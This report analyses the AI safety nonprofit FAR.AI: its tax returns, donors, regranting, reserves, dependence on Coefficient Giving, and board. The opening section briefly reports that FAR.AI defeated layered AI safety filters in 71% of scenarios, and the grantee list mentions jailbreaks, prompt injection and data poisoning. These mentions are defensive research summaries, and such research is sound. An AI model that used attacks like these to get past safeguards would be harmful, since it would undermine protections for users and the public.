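# FAR.AI: funding, budget and nonprofit governance

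## What FAR.AI is and which records show its money

FAR.AI is a US nonprofit that researches the safety and security of advanced AI systems. Its co-founders are Adam Gleave, the chief executive, and Karl Berzins, the president, according to *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*. Its research staff study how AI models fail and how attackers can make them fail. In one 2025 project, described in *FAR.AI is a research & education non-profit*, they attacked the layers of filters meant to stop a model from giving dangerous answers, and got through in 71% of catastrophic-risk scenarios where conventional attacks had never succeeded. FAR.AI also holds events, including the Alignment Workshops, which gather researchers from industry, universities and government. It runs FAR Labs, a coworking space in downtown Berkeley that opened in March 2023 (*Announcing FAR Labs, an AI safety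 coworking space*) and had 40 to 50 members in 2024. It makes grants to outside researchers, currently at three American universities and ETH Zurich.

Little of this work can cover its own costs. The mission statement on Charity Navigator's *FAR AI, Inc* describes FAR.AI's research as too expensive for a university and too far from a product for a company. FAR.AI also publishes most of its findings, and companies have little reason to pay for results that their competitors can read for free. FAR Labs hosts visitors for free for up to four weeks and prices longer memberships to cover operating costs, according to *Supporting innovation in trustworthy & secure AI*, so it leaves no surplus for research. AI companies pay for testing and consulting, but FAR.AI caps income from for-profit developers at 10% of its yearly revenue to protect its independence. Donations made up about 96% of its income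 in 2024.

### Legal history

FAR.AI began as a fiscally sponsored project of another charity, Players Philanthropy Fund, and was one for most of 2022, according to FAR.AI's disclosure page, *We are committed to transparency*. In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity receives and administers money for a project that has no charity of its own. The project can accept tax-deductible gifts from its first day, and the sponsor handles the accounts and tax filings. An AI research group was an unusual client for Players Philanthropy Fund, which describes its service in its 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* as one for professional athletes, celebrities and other philanthropists.

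FAR.AI incorporated as a California nonprofit in October 2022 under the name FAR AI, Inc. It is now a 501(c)(3) organisation, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) treats it as a charity and American donors can deduct their gifts. FAR.AI's round-up *What’s New at FAR.AI* (2023) puts the organisation's inception in July 2022, only about three months before incorporation, so either the project existed in some form before July or it stayed with its sponsor for a while after October. IRS data, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc* and Holdings' *Far Ai Inc*, put the tax exemption in November 2020, almost two years before FAR.AI incorporated. That date may be a clerical error.

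FAR.AI's own tax returns begin only with the new corporation, so they leave out its income from the months under sponsorship. For that period, FAR.AI refers readers to the accounts of its sponsor, Players Philanthropy Fund. Those accounts cover the whole fund, so one small project is hard to pick out of the totals. The fund had revenue of $73.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica, the news organisation that republishes charities' tax returns.

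### Form 990 and the timing of grants

Form 990 is the return that most tax-exempt organisations in the United States must file every year. It covers income by broad type, spending, assets, debts, the board and the salaries of the best-paid staff. FAR.AI has posted its returns for 2022, 2023 and 2024. The data site Siviq reproduces the figures from the 2024 return. The total income and spending on that return match the audited financial statements to the dollar, so it is strong public evidence for those totals.

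FAR.AI's public tax return does not show who gave the money. Charities list their large contributors on Schedule B, an attachment that goes to the IRS, but the public version omits the details. In the 2024 data, the fields for the contributor's name, address and amount contain only the word "RESTRICTED". The missing amounts matter more than the missing names, because they could show whether most of the year's contributions came from one donor or many.

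The totals also need care, because FAR.AI uses accrual accounting: it records income when it gains a right to the money, which may be well before the money arrives. Suppose that in January 2030 a donor promises a charity $900,000, payable in three yearly instalments of $300,000, and that the charity spends each instalment in the year it comes in. Leaving aside a small discount that accountants apply to later payments, the charity's books would look like this:

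| Year | Income reported | Cash received | Spending | Surplus or deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $900,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | +$600,000 |
| 2031 | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 | −$300,000 |
| 2032 | $0 | $300,000 | $300,000 | −$300,000 |

The charity's work and funding stayed level throughout, but someone who saw only the 2030 return would think it was saving two thirds of its income, and someone who saw only the 2031 return would think its donors had stopped giving. The rule has an exception for conditional promises, such as a matching pledge that pays out only as other donors give. The charity records income from such a pledge only as it meets that condition.

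The charity in the example cannot yet use its $600,000 surplus, because the donor meant the later instalments for later years. Accountants call such money restricted net assets, meaning money a charity holds that donors have limited to a stated period or purpose. A charity that receives $200,000 for a workshop, for instance, can spend it only on the workshop, even if the rent is due. Restricted money adds to a charity's reported net assets but not to the reserve it could draw on in a bad year. About two thirds of FAR.AI's net assets were restricted at the end of 2024.

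FAR.AI reported $24.3 million in income for 2024 and had received most of it by the end of the year, although donors may have meant some of the money to last for several years. Other parties still owed it $3.1 million at that point, up from $0.2 million a year earlier. Most of that sum was almost certainly grants that donors had promised but not yet paid, because FAR.AI earned only $429,091 from services in all of 2024.

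### Donors' lists and FAR.AI's own pages

Some donors publish lists of their grants, which supply the donor names that Form 990 lacks. The most important list for FAR.AI is that of Coefficient Giving, a grantmaking organisation called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. A typical entry, Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI*, lists the recipient, purpose (AI field building), amount ($1.8 million) and award date (April 2024). The award date is when the funder decided to make the grant. The entry does not show when the funder paid the money or in how many payments, so a year's entries will not add up to the income on that year's tax return even if both records are correct.

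Grantmakers also revise their entries, so the total from the same list can change over time. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* reproduces an entry for a July 2024 grant, including a final note that the amount changed in September 2025.

FAR.AI's own website is the best source for its policies, such as the cap on income from AI companies, but FAR.AI chooses which financial figures to publish there. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), it announced more than $30 million in funding commitments made during 2025 and named five principal supporters, listing Coefficient Giving first. It did not break the sum down by supporter, so the five might have committed similar amounts, or one might have committed nearly everything. Commitments are promises, possibly spread over several years, and FAR.AI has not yet posted a 2025 tax return to check them against.

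### Donor-advised funds and fiscal sponsorship

Donors' tax returns partly make up for the blank Schedule B, because foundations and grantmaking charities must report the grants they pay and name the recipients. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc* lists 25 such grants to FAR.AI from 14 givers, totaling $31.5 million between 2022 and 2025. The two largest givers by far are National Philanthropic Trust and Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

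These two institutions both administer donor-advised funds, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they are FAR.AI's main backers. A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor pays money in, takes the tax deduction at once, and later recommends grants from the account. The charity legally owns the money and makes the grant, so the tax record lists the charity rather than the donor.

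Grant announcements can be hard to match to payment records. Open Philanthropy announced that it had recommended $625,000 to FAR.AI for general support. Grantable lists a payment of exactly $625,000 in 2022, but with Silicon Valley Community Foundation as the giver and "Sciences" as the purpose. Nothing in either entry links the two, though the identical sum makes it likely that they are the same grant. A second Open Philanthropy recommendation, of $645,750 for several alignment research projects, is easier to match. The tax data for 2024 list that exact amount under Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna and the main source of the money that Coefficient Giving directs.

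So money recommended by a single grantmaker seems to have reached FAR.AI through at least two payers. A reader who searched the tax data only for Good Ventures would find $1.4 million and badly underestimate the connection. But adding the amounts on the grantmaker's published list to the payments from Silicon Valley Community Foundation would probably count some of the same dollars twice.

Fiscal sponsorship causes a similar confusion about both who received money and who gave it. While FAR.AI was a sponsored project, a gift meant for it was legally a gift to Players Philanthropy Fund. Grantable also lists two payments from that fund to FAR.AI, $300,000 in 2022 and $486,933 in 2024. The first appears to be money the sponsor had been holding for its former project. The source of the second is less clear, since Players Philanthropy Fund also operated donor-advised funds in 2024 and the payment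 may have come from one of those. Players Philanthropy Fund was probably not the original donor in either case.

FAR.AI later became a sponsor itself. From 2023 it hosted the Safe AI Forum, which runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from different countries about extreme risks from AI. During that time, the Forum's income and spending went through FAR.AI's accounts. The 2024 return lists Conor McGurk, a co-founder of the Forum, among FAR.AI's six best-paid people, with the title "Fiscally Sponsored Project Director" and total pay of $164,567. The return divides FAR.AI's programmes into research, coworking, events and grantmaking, with no separate line for the Forum, so a reader cannot subtract the Forum's costs from FAR.AI's.

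It is also unclear exactly when the Forum's money left FAR.AI's books. FAR.AI's page on the project, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, dates the separation to the second half of 2024, while *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced in May 2025 that the transfer of activities was complete. Both can be true if the Forum became independent first and moved its operations over the following months. Either way, the 2024 return includes the Forum for at least half the year.

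This affects the list of donors as well as the totals. Grantable lists a $300,000 grant from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation to FAR.AI in 2024, with no purpose given beyond the heading "Special Initiatives". The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists a grant of the same size under the same heading for 2025, made to the Forum's own charity and explicitly for the International Dialogues. The 2024 grant may well have been for the Dialogues too. If so, the Packard Foundation is listed as a FAR.AI funder because of money that FAR.AI only held on the Forum's behalf.

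## What the tax returns show of income, spending and reserves

FAR.AI's most recent published tax return covers 2024. With an extension, charities that keep their books by the calendar year can file their 2025 returns as late as mid-November 2026, and FAR.AI's was not yet on its disclosure page, *We are committed to transparency*, in late August 2026. The public figures are therefore almost two years old and exclude the more than $30 million in commitments that FAR.AI announced for 2025.

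| Year | Income | Spending | Surplus | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $1,507,686 | about $14,000 | about $1.49 million | about $1.49 million |
| 2023 | $8,076,314 | $2,800,898 | $5,275,416 | $6,769,098 |
| 2024 | $24,293,765 | $8,602,996 | $15,690,769 | $22,459,867 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Siviq, and ProPublica has the same totals for 2024. For 2022, 501c3lookup's copy of the IRS listing gives income and total assets but not spending, so the spending figure is an estimate based on the later returns. FAR.AI ended 2023 with $6.77 million in net assets after a surplus of $5.28 million, so it must have started that year with about $1.49 million. Its 2022 income was only about $14,000 more than that.

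FAR.AI's work in 2022 cost more than $14,000. The costs from before its incorporation in October are in its former sponsor's accounts, so 2022 can't serve as a baseline for growth. Between 2023 and 2024, the two full years on record, income and spending both roughly tripled.

### Income in 2024

FAR.AI received $23,254,628 in donations in 2024, along with $610,046 from investments and $429,091 from services. The investment income looks like ordinary interest. FAR.AI's savings grew from $7.2 million to $19.4 million over the year, and the income was about 4.6% of the midpoint of those two figures. It will shrink if FAR.AI spends its savings, so it is a poor substitute for donations.

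Income from services grew by about a quarter, from $339,412 in 2023, but donations grew much faster, so services' share of revenue fell from 4.2% to 1.8%. The return reports all income from services on one line, "earned revenue", which combines coworking fees with any payments for testing AI models. In its consulting policy, FAR.AI promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for for-profit developers. The return does not give that fraction, but even if AI companies had paid all of the earned revenue, it would be only 1.8%, compared with FAR.AI's cap of 10%.

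The donations are harder to trace because the public Schedule B is blank and donors' own returns show only some of them. Grantable lists $8.2 million in grants for 2024, but FAR.AI must have received roughly $20 million in cash donations that year, judging by how little of its income was still outstanding at year-end. The most likely explanation is a $14.4 million payment from National Philanthropic Trust. Grantable lists it under 2025, but it dates grants by the giver's accounting year, so a payment made in autumn 2024 by a giver whose year ends in June would appear under 2025. If that is what happened, more than half of FAR.AI's 2024 donations came through a single intermediary, and neither organization's tax return identifies the donor behind the payment.

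### Spending in 2024

FAR.AI divides its spending into four programmes, plus management:

| Area | Spending | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Research | $2,956,925 | 34% |
| Events and workshops | $1,957,949 | 23% |
| Grants to other researchers | $1,460,000 | 17% |
| FAR Labs coworking space | $1,142,509 | 13% |
| Management and general costs | $1,085,613 | 13% |

Research was the largest programme, at about a third of spending. FAR.AI reported 12 research papers for the year, as well as tests of leading AI systems and support for outside researchers. Events cost two thirds as much as research and included large Alignment Workshops in the Bay Area and Europe, and smaller meetings for specialists and policymakers.

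FAR.AI reported no fundraising costs in a year when it raised $23 million. It paid no professional fundraisers, but its staff must have spent time writing grant applications and meeting donors. That time is probably included in the management or programme figures, so the zero is not a reliable measure of efficiency.

The return also breaks down the same $8.6 million by type of expense. The largest line was information technology, at $1,925,821, or 22% of spending. Almost all of this went to programmes rather than to running the office. The return does not itemise it, but most of it was probably for computing power, because experiments on large AI models require renting specialised chips or paying companies for access to their models. FAR.AI's entire payroll, including taxes and benefits, cost only a little more, at $2,264,469.

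That payroll covered 22 employees. The count includes everyone who received wages at any point in the year, so the number on staff at any one time was probably lower. The average cost per employee was about $103,000, and only six people earned more than $100,000. These figures are low for AI research in California and suggest that many of the others worked for only part of the year. The count excludes contractors, whom FAR.AI also uses. It presumably paid them some of the $972,870 it spent on outside services other than lawyers and accountants.

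FAR.AI's other large costs included $576,049 for travel, $517,275 for rent and related costs, and $433,422 for meals and catering. The return does not break these costs down by programme, but they were probably mostly for events and FAR Labs.

### The $12 million for regranting

FAR.AI reported $24.3 million of income in 2024, almost three times its spending. That income was not its budget for the year, since about half of it was probably one grant, most of which FAR.AI was supposed to pass on to others. In June 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $12 million to support FAR.AI's own grantmaking in technical AI safety, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR AI — AI Safety Regranting*. Passing on a donor's money in this way, called regranting, lets a large funder support many small projects without assessing each one itself.

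FAR.AI does not take open applications for this money. Its grantmaking page, *Funding groundbreaking research in AI safety*, explains that it considers only researchers whom experts have nominated, because it has limited capacity to evaluate proposals. It plans to add public calls for proposals on chosen topics. The page names four grantees:

- Nicholas Tomlin, at UC Berkeley, studies how to explain the decisions of AI systems that outperform people, starting with chess and Go.
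- Wenbo Guo, at UC Santa Barbara, is building automated tests that attack language models both during training and in use.
- Ashwinee Panda, at the University of Maryland, works on making safety training harder to undo, for instance by jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) or by further training.
- Florian Tramèr, at ETH Zurich, studies several weaknesses of AI systems, including poisoned training data and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads.

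The page does not give the size or date of any of these grants. On its 2024 return, FAR.AI reported $1.46 million in grants, up from $45,000 in 2023. Its description of the programme mentions "subgrantees", but the schedule of foreign grants lists only one payment, a wire of $1.46 million to an unnamed organisation in Europe for "research studies". FAR.AI reported no grants to American organisations that year, so it must have recorded the awards at the three American universities later or under another heading.

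ETH Zurich is the only European institution among the grantees named on FAR.AI's website, so it is the natural guess for the recipient. The return does not confirm this, and FAR.AI may have funded organisations that it does not name there.

If the $1.46 million came out of Open Philanthropy's grant, about $10.5 million of that grant was left at the end of 2024. The remainder would last about seven years at the same rate, but the first year is a poor guide to later spending because the grant was only half a year old, and finding and approving projects for a new programme usually takes time.

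This grant also makes it harder to judge how far FAR.AI depends on its largest donors. It makes up a large share of the income on the return, but relatively little of it was meant for FAR.AI's own work. Without this grant from Open Philanthropy, FAR.AI would have had a much smaller grantmaking programme but would still have paid its researchers. A fair measure of dependence should therefore count regranting money separately from money for salaries, computing and rent.

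### Money for later years

Some of the remaining income was for FAR.AI's own work but covered more than one year. In April 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended $2.16 million over three years for general support (Good Ventures, *FAR.AI — General Support (2024)*) and $1.8 million over two years for events and outreach (Open Philanthropy, *FAR AI — AI Field Building*). Under the accounting rules for promised grants, FAR.AI would normally have reported both in full in 2024, unless they came with conditions. The exact amount it reported for general support is uncertain because the funder changed the grant amount in July 2025.

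The balance sheet gives a better idea of what FAR.AI had available for the year. Charities record restricted and unrestricted money separately. Restricted money becomes unrestricted when the charity spends it on its intended purpose or when the period the donor specified arrives, and all spending is deducted from the unrestricted total. FAR.AI's unrestricted net assets rose by $2.3 million in 2024 after it had spent $8.6 million, so about $10.9 million must have entered the unrestricted total during the year.

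That $10.9 million is the closest figure in the return to a 2024 budget, and it is less than half of the reported income. It includes the $1.46 million for regranting, so FAR.AI had about $9.5 million for its own work and spent $7.1 million of it. Of the reported $15.7 million surplus, $13.4 million was an increase in restricted money, and FAR.AI could save or spend the remaining $2.3 million as it liked.

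### Reserves

At the end of 2024 FAR.AI had net assets of $22.46 million, of which donors had restricted $14.80 million. Because of these restrictions, dividing total net assets by the year's spending greatly overstates the reserve, at more than two and a half years. The return does not list the purposes of the restricted money. Unspent regranting money probably accounts for about $10.5 million of it, and later instalments of the multi-year grants could explain much of the rest.

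The other $7.66 million was unrestricted. FAR.AI spent $7.14 million in 2024 apart from regranting, or about $595,000 a month, so its unrestricted money would have covered roughly 13 months of its own work. This calculation assumes that FAR.AI receives no new income, keeps spending at the 2024 rate and pays for regranting only from the grant meant for it. It also treats all $7.66 million as money ready to spend. Changing these assumptions one at a time gives the following results:

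| Assumption | How long the reserve lasts |
|---|---|
| Spending stays at the 2024 level, without regranting | 12.9 months |
| Same, but leaving out equipment, prepaid bills and "other assets" | 12.0 months |
| FAR.AI also pays for regranting from its reserve | 10.7 months |
| Spending without regranting rises by half | 8.6 months |
| Spending without regranting doubles | 6.4 months |

The result depends most on growth in spending. FAR.AI tripled its spending in one year and has since announced plans to hire many more researchers, so it could easily have moved into the bottom two rows unless its reserve also grew.

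Some of the simplifications make the 13-month estimate too low. FAR.AI could keep paying for its own work with part of its restricted money, since a grant for events, for example, can still fund them after other income stops. The 2024 spending also includes the costs of the Safe AI Forum, the sponsored project that later left. But if some of the $3.1 million still owed to FAR.AI at the end of the year was unrestricted, FAR.AI had not yet received part of the reserve.

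FAR.AI owed only $562,647, which the calculation already deducts because it uses net assets (assets minus liabilities). The largest debt, $331,626, is labeled "Federal income taxes", which is surprising for a tax-exempt charity. That label is preprinted on the first row of the tax form's list of other liabilities, so FAR.AI or its accountant may have entered a different debt there. In the notes to the same return, FAR.AI reported no significant uncertain tax positions.

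The return also omits most of the conditions attached to FAR.AI's grants. A charity does not count a conditional promise as income until it meets the conditions, so FAR.AI could have had more support lined up at the end of 2024 than its balance sheet shows. Its donors could also have had more power over its future plans than the totals suggest.

FAR.AI's reserve grew during 2024, but its spending grew faster. At the end of 2023 it had $5.34 million in unrestricted money, enough for about 23 months of that year's spending without grants. A year later it had about $7.6 million, but its monthly costs had risen so much that this would have lasted about 13 months, leaving it less time to replace a major donor.

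## What the donors' records show, and how much comes from one of them

Coefficient Giving has recommended about $60 million in grants to FAR.AI since 2022, far more than any other donor with published figures. It recommended all of these grants before changing its name from Open Philanthropy, so its records list them under the old name.

| Award date | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
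| 2022 | $463,693 | 18 months | Research on misalignment in language models |
| December 2022 | $625,000 | – | General support |
| March 2023 | $280,000 | – | FAR Labs |
| About 2023 | $166,500 | – | Alignment Workshop before the NeurIPS 2023 conference |
| About 2023 | $49,500 | – | Inverse Scaling Prize, a research contest |
| Not stated | $50,000 | – | Research on interpreting AI models |
| January 2024 | $645,750 | – | Alignment projects by independent researchers |
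| April 2024 | $2,160,000 | 3 years | General support |
| April 2024 | $1,800,000 | 2 years | Events and outreach |
| 2024 | $1,700,000 | 3 years | FAR Labs |
| June 2024 | $12,000,000 | – | Regranting |
| 2024 | $2,400,000 | – | More projects by independent researchers |
| Not stated | $2,420,253 | 2 years | Communications and outreach |
| April 2025 | $6,650,000 | 2 years | Further support |
| September 2025 | $28,675,000 | 3 years | Larger research team, fellowships, governance team |

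Ten of the fifteen amounts appear on the websites of Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures. For example, Open Philanthropy's *FAR AI — General Support (2022)* lists the December 2022 grant and links to the workshop grant. The amounts for the first and largest grants come from Longterm Wiki's copies of the grantmaker's entries, *FAR.AI — Language Model Misalignment (2022)* and *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*. FAR.AI confirms the $12 million on its page *FAR.AI Grant Program*. The $49,500 figure comes from Good Ventures' tax data.

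The total is approximate. It includes a grant that Open Philanthropy first published as $2.4 million, but in September 2025 Open Philanthropy changed the amount of a July 2024 grant, probably this one. The total may also omit a grant. In its entry for the April 2024 general support, Good Ventures mentions earlier support in July 2023, which could be the workshop grant or one that is not in the table.

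About $15 million of the total was for other people's research. This includes the regranting money and the two grants for independent researchers, whom Ethan Perez was to mentor, according to Open Philanthropy. That leaves about $45 million for FAR.AI's own research, events and coworking space, most of it awarded in 2025. The grants from before 2024 come to about $1.6 million.

### Jaan Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Fund

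In 2023 FAR.AI's largest known donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. He gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a programme that evaluates applicants and recommends grants to wealthy funders. Its recommendations for FAR.AI are all for general support:

| Round | Funder | Grant | Matching pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, second half | Tallinn | $524,000 | – |
| 2023, first half | Tallinn | $3,091,000 (two grants) | – |
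| 2023, second half | Tallinn | $464,000 | – |
| 2024 | Tallinn | $383,000 | – |
| 2025 | Tallinn | $200,000 | $719,000 |
| 2026 | Tallinn | $7,000 | $97,000 |
| 2026 | Dustin Moskovitz | $771,000 | – |

SFF's two 2023 rounds came to $3.56 million, or 44% of the income FAR.AI reported that year. The known Open Philanthropy grants from 2023 come to about half a million dollars. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, recommended $1,858,000 for general support in July 2023. It also funded some grants in SFF's second 2023 round, so adding its grant to SFF's total could count some money twice.

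SFF also lists $580,000 in 2024 for the Safe AI Forum, which FAR.AI hosted at the time. That was more than SFF recommended for FAR.AI itself that year.

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve evaluators drew curves estimating how much good each extra dollar given to an applicant would do. The first $100,000 might keep a small research group open, for instance, while the tenth $100,000 might achieve much less. Tallinn set similar curves for how far he wanted to defer to each evaluator. Software used all the curves to calculate grants, which Tallinn could adjust.

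The process produced a recommendation of $919,000 for FAR.AI, of which $676,000 came from a simulated evaluator that averaged the judgements of the other twelve. The remaining $243,000 came from the three panels of human evaluators, so FAR.AI probably had moderate support from many evaluators rather than strong support from a few.

FAR.AI could not count on receiving the full $919,000, because $719,000 of it was a matching pledge. SFF had awarded the other $200,000 as an advance before the round ended. SFF offers several matching rates. If Tallinn gave three dollars for every outside dollar, FAR.AI would need to raise about $240,000 to collect the full pledge. At fifty cents per dollar, it would need $1.44 million. If a grant from Coefficient Giving counts as outside money, FAR.AI might have been able to collect the whole pledge without finding a new donor.

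In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a funder and supplied 88% of the $875,000 that SFF recommended for FAR.AI. SFF evaluates grants separately from Coefficient Giving, so FAR.AI had to persuade a different group of people. But Moskovitz's foundation already finances most of Coefficient Giving's grants, so counting SFF as a second donor that year would make FAR.AI's funding look more diverse than it was.

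### Matching grants to payments

One of SFF's recommendations matches a payment in the tax data, as do Open Philanthropy's grants of $625,000 and $645,750. Grantable records a 2022 payment of $524,000 from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away. In the second half of that year, SFF recommended that Tallinn give exactly that amount.

The largest payment in the tax data, $14,420,253 from National Philanthropic Trust, exactly equals the sum of the $12,000,000 regranting grant and a $2,420,253 grant that Good Ventures lists for communications and outreach. No record states that Open Philanthropy was behind the payment, so this is an inference, but a figure as irregular as $2,420,253 is very unlikely to match by coincidence.

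The timing also fits if only part of the $14.4 million arrived in 2024. Adding the $12 million for regranting to the $8.2 million that Grantable lists for 2024 gives $20.2 million, close to FAR.AI's estimated cash donations that year, while adding the full $14.4 million would exceed the estimate. Most likely, the regranting money arrived in 2024 and the communications money in early 2025, both within the same accounting year for National Philanthropic Trust.

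Silicon Valley Community Foundation's payments are harder to interpret. The foundation paid FAR.AI $6,015,000 in 2024, close to the $5,660,000 total of Open Philanthropy's grants that year for general support, events and FAR Labs, at the amounts now listed. Open Philanthropy later revised the general support grant, which might explain the difference. But the foundation also paid FAR.AI $4.2 million in 2023, about eight times as much as Open Philanthropy's known grants from that year. Either a large Open Philanthropy grant is missing from the table or other donors also gave through the foundation, as they could have done again in 2024.

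### Open Philanthropy's share of 2024 donations

FAR.AI reported $23.3 million in donations in 2024. The share from Open Philanthropy depends mainly on who funded the Silicon Valley Community Foundation payment. In the last column, both Open Philanthropy's grants and the total exclude the $12 million for regranting.

| Payments counted as Open Philanthropy's | Share of all donations | Share without regranting |
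|---|---|---|
| National Philanthropic Trust and Good Ventures only | 65% | 27% |
| Those two plus Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 91% | 81% |
| All three, but with the communications grant counted in 2025 | 80% | 59% |

The second row is probably closest. Open Philanthropy lists about $8.7 million in grants dated 2024, excluding the regranting and communications grants. That is more than the $6.7 million that Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Good Ventures together paid that year. Promised grants can count as income before the money arrives, so the payments may understate how much of the reported income came from Open Philanthropy. The share can't have been much higher than 91%, though, because other donors in the tax data paid FAR.AI about $1.5 million.

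Open Philanthropy probably supplied about nine tenths of FAR.AI's donations in 2024, and about four fifths of those that were not for regranting. The smaller figure is the better measure of FAR.AI's dependence on Open Philanthropy. In 2023, Tallinn and probably the Future of Life Institute gave more than Open Philanthropy.

### The January 2026 announcement

In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, published on 14 January 2026, FAR.AI credited its 2025 funding to "a diverse group of leading organizations" and named five principal supporters: Coefficient Giving; SFF; Schmidt Sciences, the research funder founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt; the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University; and the AI Safety Fund.

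Coefficient Giving's two 2025 grants total $35.3 million, so they alone would account for the "over $30 million" in the headline. SFF's $919,000, including the matching pledge, was less than 3% of Coefficient Giving's total. The announcement gives no figures for the other three supporters, Schmidt Sciences, CSET and the AI Safety Fund. Together they would have to have committed more than $3 million for Coefficient Giving's share of the five supporters' commitments to fall below 90%, and more than $34 million for it to fall below half. In the second case, the headline figure would have been far too low.

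The donors are also less independent of one another than they appear. Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch CSET, according to a copy of its grant page in Granted AI's *1,000+ Opportunities*. CSET opened in 2019, so that grant had probably run out by 2025, and CSET may have paid FAR.AI with money from another funder. Still, CSET's support is weaker evidence that FAR.AI's funding is diversified than support from a funder with no ties to Open Philanthropy would be.

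The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body formed by leading AI companies, supports the AI Safety Fund. A grant from the fund may therefore make FAR.AI less dependent on Coefficient Giving but bring it closer to the companies whose models it tests.

FAR.AI planned to spend the new money in four areas:

- It would double its technical research team, from 15 people to more than 30, within a year.
- A new governance team would work with governments and think tanks on ways to check AI developers' safety claims.
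- New fellowships and internships would train more than 20 people a year.
- The Alignment Workshops would grow from two a year to three and reach new regions, including Asia. FAR.AI also planned specialist workshops and hackathons.

The first three closely match the stated purpose of Coefficient Giving's September 2025 grant, which, according to Longterm Wiki, was to expand the research team, start an internship and fellowship programme, and launch a governance team. Other donors may be contributing to these plans, but this grant was meant to pay for most of the expansion. Spread evenly over three years, it would provide about $9.6 million a year, more than FAR.AI's total spending in 2024.

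### Whether the dependence matters

The most concrete danger is that a donor changes its priorities. One large donor's support has already shrunk. Tallinn's grants through SFF, excluding matching pledges, fell from $3.56 million in 2023 to $7,000 in 2026. The evaluators may have thought no less of FAR.AI's work, since SFF's method favours organisations for which an extra dollar would do the most good, and a dollar may do less for one that already has $35 million in new commitments. FAR.AI kept growing because Open Philanthropy's support increased by much more than Tallinn's fell.

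Replacing Coefficient Giving would be much harder. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $34.9 million in its entire 2025 round, and its largest listed recommendation was about $2 million. To replace the yearly value of the September 2025 grant, FAR.AI would need more than a quarter of such a round. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) suggested that other donors could give FAR.AI another $250,000 to $610,000. Even the higher amount would replace only about three weeks of the grant.

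Both FAR.AI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) treat reliance on a few donors as a weakness. SFF says its matching pledges are partly meant to make the organisations it supports more financially robust and independent. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI argues that diversified funding helps it survive changes in the funding environment and protects the independence of its research. These are good arguments for having several donors, but the known figures suggest that FAR.AI's funding is not yet diversified.

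Long grants reduce the danger of relying on one donor. In its announcement, FAR.AI presents its new commitments as a way to offer long-term jobs and build programmes that outlast a single funding cycle. The September 2025 grant should last until about 2028, which would give FAR.AI time to look for other donors or shrink gradually if Coefficient Giving decided not to renew it. This protection is incomplete, because Coefficient Giving changed the amount of its three-year general support grant in July 2025, more than a year after awarding it. The entry for that grant does not show whether the amount went up or down.

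A donor could also affect which research FAR.AI does, even without meaning to. Staff who expect one organisation to decide on their next grant might avoid projects they think it would dislike. This could happen with grants for specific purposes, which made up most of the money Open Philanthropy recommended. Only about 5% of it was for general support, which FAR.AI can spend as it chooses, while all of SFF's recommendations for FAR.AI were for general support. But a grant for a specific purpose is not evidence of pressure, because FAR.AI may have proposed the project itself.

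The two organisations also have similar aims. Open Philanthropy said it made its 2022 grant because of FAR.AI's work on making AI systems "more trustworthy and beneficial to society", which is almost exactly how FAR.AI describes its own mission. These shared aims make the donor less likely to push FAR.AI towards work it does not believe in, but they offer less protection if the two disagree about which research best serves them.

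FAR.AI defends its funding model mainly by arguing, in *We are committed to transparency*, that philanthropy keeps it independent and lets it work on problems that AI companies neglect. This is a strong argument against relying on those companies, which could stop paying if they disliked what FAR.AI found when it looked for flaws in their products, but it doesn't justify relying on one philanthropic donor rather than several.

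## Who governs FAR.AI and what protects its independence

No donor has a formal vote at FAR.AI. In its 2024 tax return, available through Siviq, FAR.AI reported that it has no members and that nobody outside the board can appoint a director or has to approve the board's decisions. The directors therefore choose their own successors, though a donor who disliked their decisions could stop giving.

FAR.AI's staff page, *Meet the people behind FAR.AI*, lists three directors: Adam Gleave (chief executive), Lawrence Chan (secretary) and Sawyer Bernath (treasurer). The 2024 return names the same three people. Gleave works full time, while Chan and Bernath are unpaid and spend about an hour a week on FAR.AI.

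FAR.AI may now have a fourth director. *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* lists Bri Treece as a board member. Treece is co-founder and president of Fathom, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, and was previously chief operating officer of the Center for AI Safety, according to *Bri Treece*. The 2024 return does not mention Treece, who probably joined later.

### What "independent" means

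FAR.AI counted two of its three directors as independent in 2024. These must be Chan and Bernath, since Gleave draws a salary. Charities cannot use their own definition of the word here, as IRS's *Form 990 Part VI* explains. Under the IRS instructions for the form, a director is independent if all of the following were true throughout the year:

- Neither the charity nor a related organisation paid the director as an officer or employee.
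- The director earned no more than $10,000 from them as a contractor.
- Neither the director nor a family member took part in certain transactions with the charity, such as loans.
- Neither took part in similar transactions with a related organisation.

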